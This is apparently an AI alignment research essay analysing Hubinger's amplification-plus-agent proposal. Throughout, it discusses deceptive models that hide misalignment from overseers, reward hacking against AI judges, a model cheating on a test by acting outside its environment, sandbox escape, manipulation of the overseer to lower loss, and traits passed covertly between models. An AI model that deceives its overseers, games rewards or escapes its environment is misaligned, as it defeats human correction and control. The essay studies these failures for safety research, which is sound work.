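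Even an accurate prediction can do harm if it changes what happens. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model whose forecast of a stock market fall causes a sell-off, making the forecast come true. They worry that a predictor might steer the world towards whatever is easiest to predict. The eleventh proposal contains such a loop, though Hubinger does not mention it. Amp(M) predicts the agent's behaviour and also decides how heavily to penalise the agent in training. If M's answers convinced the human that unpredictable agents were dangerous, training would produce a more predictable agent, and M's prediction loss would fall. The loop does no harm if M is myopic.

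By 2023 Hubinger had a more basic objection to predicting an agent. He and his colleagues consider it "highly unsafe" to ask a predictive model to predict itself or another AI system, because the predicted system may not be safe, and they recommend predicting humans instead. They point out that nobody should trust a person who is doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, even though that person has only human abilities. M's prediction loss goes against their advice, although its imitation loss follows it. During training the risk is limited, because the human knows that M is forecasting the agent's behaviour and not recommending it. After deployment, the risk depends on what people ask M.

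### An answerer where people want agents

If M is HCH at minimal loss, it can do whatever HCH can do. What HCH can do depends on whether people can always break a problem they can't solve into parts that they can solve. Hubinger says amplification will not be competitive on problems that need a flash of insight no tree of humans could replicate, if such problems exist.

Opinions about HCH's ability differ widely. In a comment on Paul Christiano's post, cousin_it asked what a tree of ten levels could achieve if each person had one day and ten questions. The tree would do about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that nobody in the tree could become fluent in calculus in their one day.

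The agent, by contrast, can practise a task millions of times. If practice gives it a skill that people can't gain by deliberation, M at the HCH optimum doesn't have that skill. Developers who wanted to keep the skill would have to accept a model that differs from HCH. Adding the agent may therefore make training faster without raising the limit on what M can do.

M also only answers questions, whereas many users now want a model that acts. In 2020 Hubinger expected amplification to be competitive at highly cognitive tasks such as general decision-making, but not at fine motor control. A person can easily act on M's advice when there are only a few large decisions to make. But the software-engineering runs in Lambert's 2026 slides typically took hundreds of turns, and a company would be unlikely to pay someone to carry out that many instructions from M when a rival's agent could do the job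 alone.

Developers could get round this with a short program that repeatedly queries M for the next action, carries it out and feeds back the result. If the program queries M for the action the agent would take, it recreates the agent. With a perfect M, the program would turn right at the junction in the maze exactly as often as the agent did. The same would be true at every later junction, so any entire run would be as likely as it was for the agent. The agent's behaviour, including any bad behaviour that oversight had missed, would therefore remain after the developers deleted its network.

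If the program asks M what to do, M at its optimum gives HCH's answer, which comes from people trying to help the user. This is the strongest argument for deploying M instead of the agent. However, those people would know the agent was very good at the task. If one of them asked M what the agent would have done and passed the answer on, the user would get the agent's action. The developers could tell them to recommend only actions whose purpose they understood, but M would then lose some of the agent's best moves along with the dangerous ones.

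## Whether either model could become deceptive during training: inner alignment

Even if HCH is safe, gradient descent could produce a model that imitates it well for the wrong reasons. Hubinger calls inner alignment "particularly tricky" for this proposal. The developers have to keep both M and the agent from becoming deceptive, and they rely on Amp(M) to oversee both.

### How M can help to inspect itself

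Hubinger hopes that Amp(M) can check M, even though it contains M, because it can put more effort into the task. M answers a question in one go, whereas the human can ask M thousands of questions, compare the answers and check them with transparency tools. M might be unable to predict reliably how it would behave in some unusual situation, but it might correctly describe what one small part of its network responds to. The human could then combine many such descriptions.

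This works only if M is still honest when it gives the descriptions. In a simpler proposal, the human inspects M at intervals with help from an earlier version of M, so M may already be deceptive and hiding it by the time of an inspection. Training on the oversight loss throughout should avoid this by pushing M away from deception before it starts.

One reader of Hubinger's forum post pointed out that an earlier version of M could become deceptive while inspecting the latest one. Suppose the latest version works out that its goals differ from the human's and that it had better hide this. The earlier version would come across the same reasoning during the inspection and might draw the same conclusion about itself. Hubinger agreed that this could be quite difficult to prevent, and suggested checking that the earlier version is myopic, which should rule this out.

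M may also become stronger than its overseer. With regular inspections, the overseer is at least as strong as any model that M has learned to imitate, but M could surpass those models by finding a more compact way to do what they do. Hubinger thinks M has to do this, or training would cost too much. Even a stronger overseer could fail if hiding deception is easier than finding it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), uses 25 expert interviews to examine how well today's oversight would work as AI systems become more capable.

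### Training against the inspector

The oversight loss falls whenever Amp(M) lowers its estimate of the risk, whether M has become safer or only looks safer. Another reader worried that training on such a check would produce a model that only appears to pass, with faults that are harder to find than if developers had not trained on the check. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the check only has to work until M becomes deceptive. If M never becomes deceptive, it never optimizes against the check, and the developers face only ordinary overfitting, which he thought they could solve.

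An experiment at Google DeepMind makes this look optimistic. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The reward came from a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged each solution without seeing the right answer and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It was learning to convince the judge instead of solving the problems. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

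Nobody had given the model a hidden goal, so this is the kind of failure Hubinger regards as overfitting. But the usual test for overfitting, checking whether the model's score drops on new examples, would not have revealed it. The reward also rose on problems kept out of training, because the judge made the same mistakes there. Kenton and colleagues could see the failure only because they had the true answers, but nobody has true answers about whether M would ever behave catastrophically. The developers could keep some transparency tools out of training for a final check, but this would help only if those tools could catch problems that the tools used in training missed.

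Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a critic. The same model both proposed a solution and, as the critic, attacked it, and the critic received more reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap. When the researchers weakened the judge, letting the proposer reply to the critic recovered much of the lost accuracy.

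The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs with no length limit, it won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate works only if both sides are trying to win, and that models that are already misaligned could collude.

Hubinger's design has no such critic. The human gets help from M, but the objective doesn't reward M for finding faults in itself. Adding a critic would be sensible, though the developers would need it in place before any deception began. Amp(M) does have one advantage over the judge in the experiment, because it improves as M improves. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will find flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Amp(M) is not fixed, although the human in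 it changes much more slowly than M.

### Whether M's objective is myopic

Hubinger expects myopia to be easier to verify in this proposal than in the tenth, where M's training includes a reward earned over many steps. Here M only has to imitate and predict, and he concludes that "our loss is entirely myopic".

This is true of any single prediction, but a far-sighted M could still lower its later losses by turning the human against unpredictable agents, much as it might give blank answers in ordinary amplification. If the penalty then pushed the agent in the maze to turn right with probability 0.99 instead of 0.9, M's lowest possible loss would fall from 0.325 nats per turn to 0.056.

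Gradient descent does not normally reward M for this, because each adjustment treats the agent as fixed. But if the developers trained several versions of M and kept the one with the lowest total loss, they could accidentally select for it. An M that had somehow acquired the goal of lowering its future loss would also have a reason to do it. A myopic loss therefore makes a myopic model more likely but does not ensure one, so Hubinger also wants to verify that the model is myopic.

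He cautions, however, that if the agent is sufficiently non-myopic, it may be hard for M to predict the agent while staying myopic itself. M would have to work through the agent's plans, just as a chess commentator has to work out a grandmaster's plan to predict the next move. An overseer inspecting M would then find long-term planning, and would have to establish that M used it only to predict the agent and never to choose its own answers.

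The best evidence that myopic training changes behaviour comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind study. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for rewards that arrive later. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) credits an action only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The researchers compared the two methods in three environments.

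In one, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time and their nationality 100 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Models trained by either method soon avoided the penalty, but the one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than was possible without using nationality. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply and the MONA model's stayed the same.

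In the second environment, the model wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program, which had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced tests that were correct but too easy. MONA earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had held back. The third environment was a small grid world in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 for each step. The further ahead its training let it plan, the more likely it was to tamper with a camera to score twice.

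These results support Hubinger's preference for a myopic loss, but Farquhar and colleagues did not look inside any model to check whether it was myopic. They also warn that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee good behaviour, since a model may pursue long-term plans for reasons its training did not directly encourage.

In a variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on what happened when a frozen model made the final decision, and the decisions again depended on nationality. By analogy, Hubinger's developers should score M's predictions only against an agent that those predictions have not yet influenced. Farquhar and colleagues also note that MONA does not prevent tricks that earn reward within a single step, so even a perfectly myopic M could lower its oversight loss by giving the human a false sense of safety in the current step.

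### What the agent could do before the developers discard it

The agent is non-myopic by design, because it learns to earn reward over many steps. The developers could train it with MONA instead, but Farquhar and colleagues expect that such an agent would rarely, if ever, find strategies that surprise human experts, and the developers may have wanted the agent for those strategies. Hubinger sees two ways an agent trained without MONA could do serious harm if it were deceptive and capable enough.

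It could break out of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it trains, and act directly on the world. Throwing it away later would not undo any damage. AISI describes a milder case, in which a model trying to cheat on an accidentally impossible test acted outside its test environment but did no damage.

The agent could also choose its actions to influence M's training. M learns by helping a human predict the agent, so everything the agent does can affect what M learns. Nobody seems to have tested whether an agent could exploit this on purpose, but there is evidence that traits can pass from one model to another unintentionally.

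In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed everything except the numbers from its outputs. A student model trained on those numbers often acquired the same preference. Their explanation was that if both models start with the same weights, learning to match the teacher's outputs also makes the student more like the teacher in other ways.

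Researchers still dispute how robust this effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole model. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the wording around the question. One student model named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training, but in 12.9 per cent when the researchers left the instruction out.

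In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the weights of a small, 160-million-parameter model. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different origins. The table shows the share of students whose preference ended up stronger than any control student's, and the median increase among those students.

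| Teacher and student | Share of students above every control | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

In Hubinger's procedure, much of the influence between the models passes through scores, so number sequences are not a close match for it. Kim and Choi (2026) studied influence through scores in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. A small student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with a hidden preference for one animal scored them. The student saw only its own lists and the scores. In 17 of 48 settings, its preferences moved measurably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of two animals'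 names by several per cent. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

This resembles the way Amp(M) scores the agent, so M could pass traits to the agent as well as pick them up from it. The obvious precaution is to build M and the agent from different families of models, but M might understand the agent more easily if they shared an origin.

### Whether Amp(M) can know what the agent knows

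An overseer can be more intelligent than an agent and still miss something the agent came across in its work. For example, an agent writing a novel might copy from an obscure book, and an overseer that did not know the book would reward the result as original. Christiano calls this the problem of informed oversight. An overseer that knew whatever the agent knew would recognise the copying and could penalise it.

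Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to define this kind of knowledge. The overseer's beliefs "dominate" the agent's, from our point of view, if we would always go with the overseer's answer, even after hearing what the agent believes. For any quantity X and any information Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ] = E[Eₒ[X] | Φ]

where E is our own expectation and Eₒ is the overseer's. Suppose the overseer puts the chance that a program has a security flaw at 2 per cent, while the agent's behaviour implies 30 per cent. If the overseer dominates, our estimate after hearing both figures is 2 per cent. If the agent's figure would make us raise ours, we think the agent may know something that the overseer doesn't.

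The developers can learn the overseer's beliefs by asking it, but they can't rely on a deceptive agent to answer honestly. Christiano therefore allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the agent, such as inferring from a chess program's moves which side it expects to win. An oversight method is "ascription universal" if, for any agent, it provides an overseer that dominates every set of beliefs we could reasonably ascribe to that agent. The overseer can be a little more powerful than the agent, and in the practical version it can also inspect the agent or train alongside it.

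Amp(M) with transparency tools is an overseer of this practical kind. Christiano thought that none of the practical candidates he listed, including HCH with such tools, was plausibly universal without another mechanism. The definition of universality also covers only what the agent knows now. For example, an agent that would misbehave if it saw the factors of RSA-2048 may not currently believe that it will misbehave.

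The prediction loss might be part of the missing mechanism. Hubinger hopes it will make Amp(M) predict the agent's behavior well enough to foresee the agent becoming deceptive.

### Why rare disasters hardly affect the prediction loss

The difficulty is that the loss rewards accuracy about what the agent usually does. Suppose that at each step the agent has a one in a million chance of doing something disastrous, and Amp(M) puts the chance at one in a hundred million. With p for the true probability and q for the estimate, the expected extra loss is

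p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.0000036 nats per step

In the maze, if M predicts that the agent turns right with probability 0.99 when the true probability is 0.9, its expected loss rises by about 0.145 nats. That is 40,000 times the increase from predicting a disaster on one step in 100 million when the true rate is one in a million. If M has limited capacity, training will use that capacity to predict the turns. Yet over a million steps the agent has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster, and Amp(M) would estimate that chance at about 1 per cent.

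The average loss also doesn't show how rarely training corrects the overconfident estimate. On every step without a disaster, that estimate has a lower loss than the accurate one, by about a millionth of a nat. The accurate estimate has the lower loss, by 4.6 nats, only when a disaster happens on a step that Amp(M) is predicting. If Amp(M) predicts one step in a thousand, this happens about once in a billion steps. If a deceptive agent behaved perfectly throughout training, there would be no correction, and the prediction loss would keep rewarding Amp(M) for trusting it.

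The developers could give rare events more weight, or put the agent in situations where a disaster is more likely. Neither measure would help with a trigger the developers cannot produce. Relaxed adversarial training lets Amp(M) consider a description of such a trigger, but the prediction loss cannot score an answer about a situation that never occurs. Amp(M) would have to get that answer by inspecting the agent's mechanism, so in the most dangerous cases, overseeing the agent depends on the same transparency tools as overseeing M.
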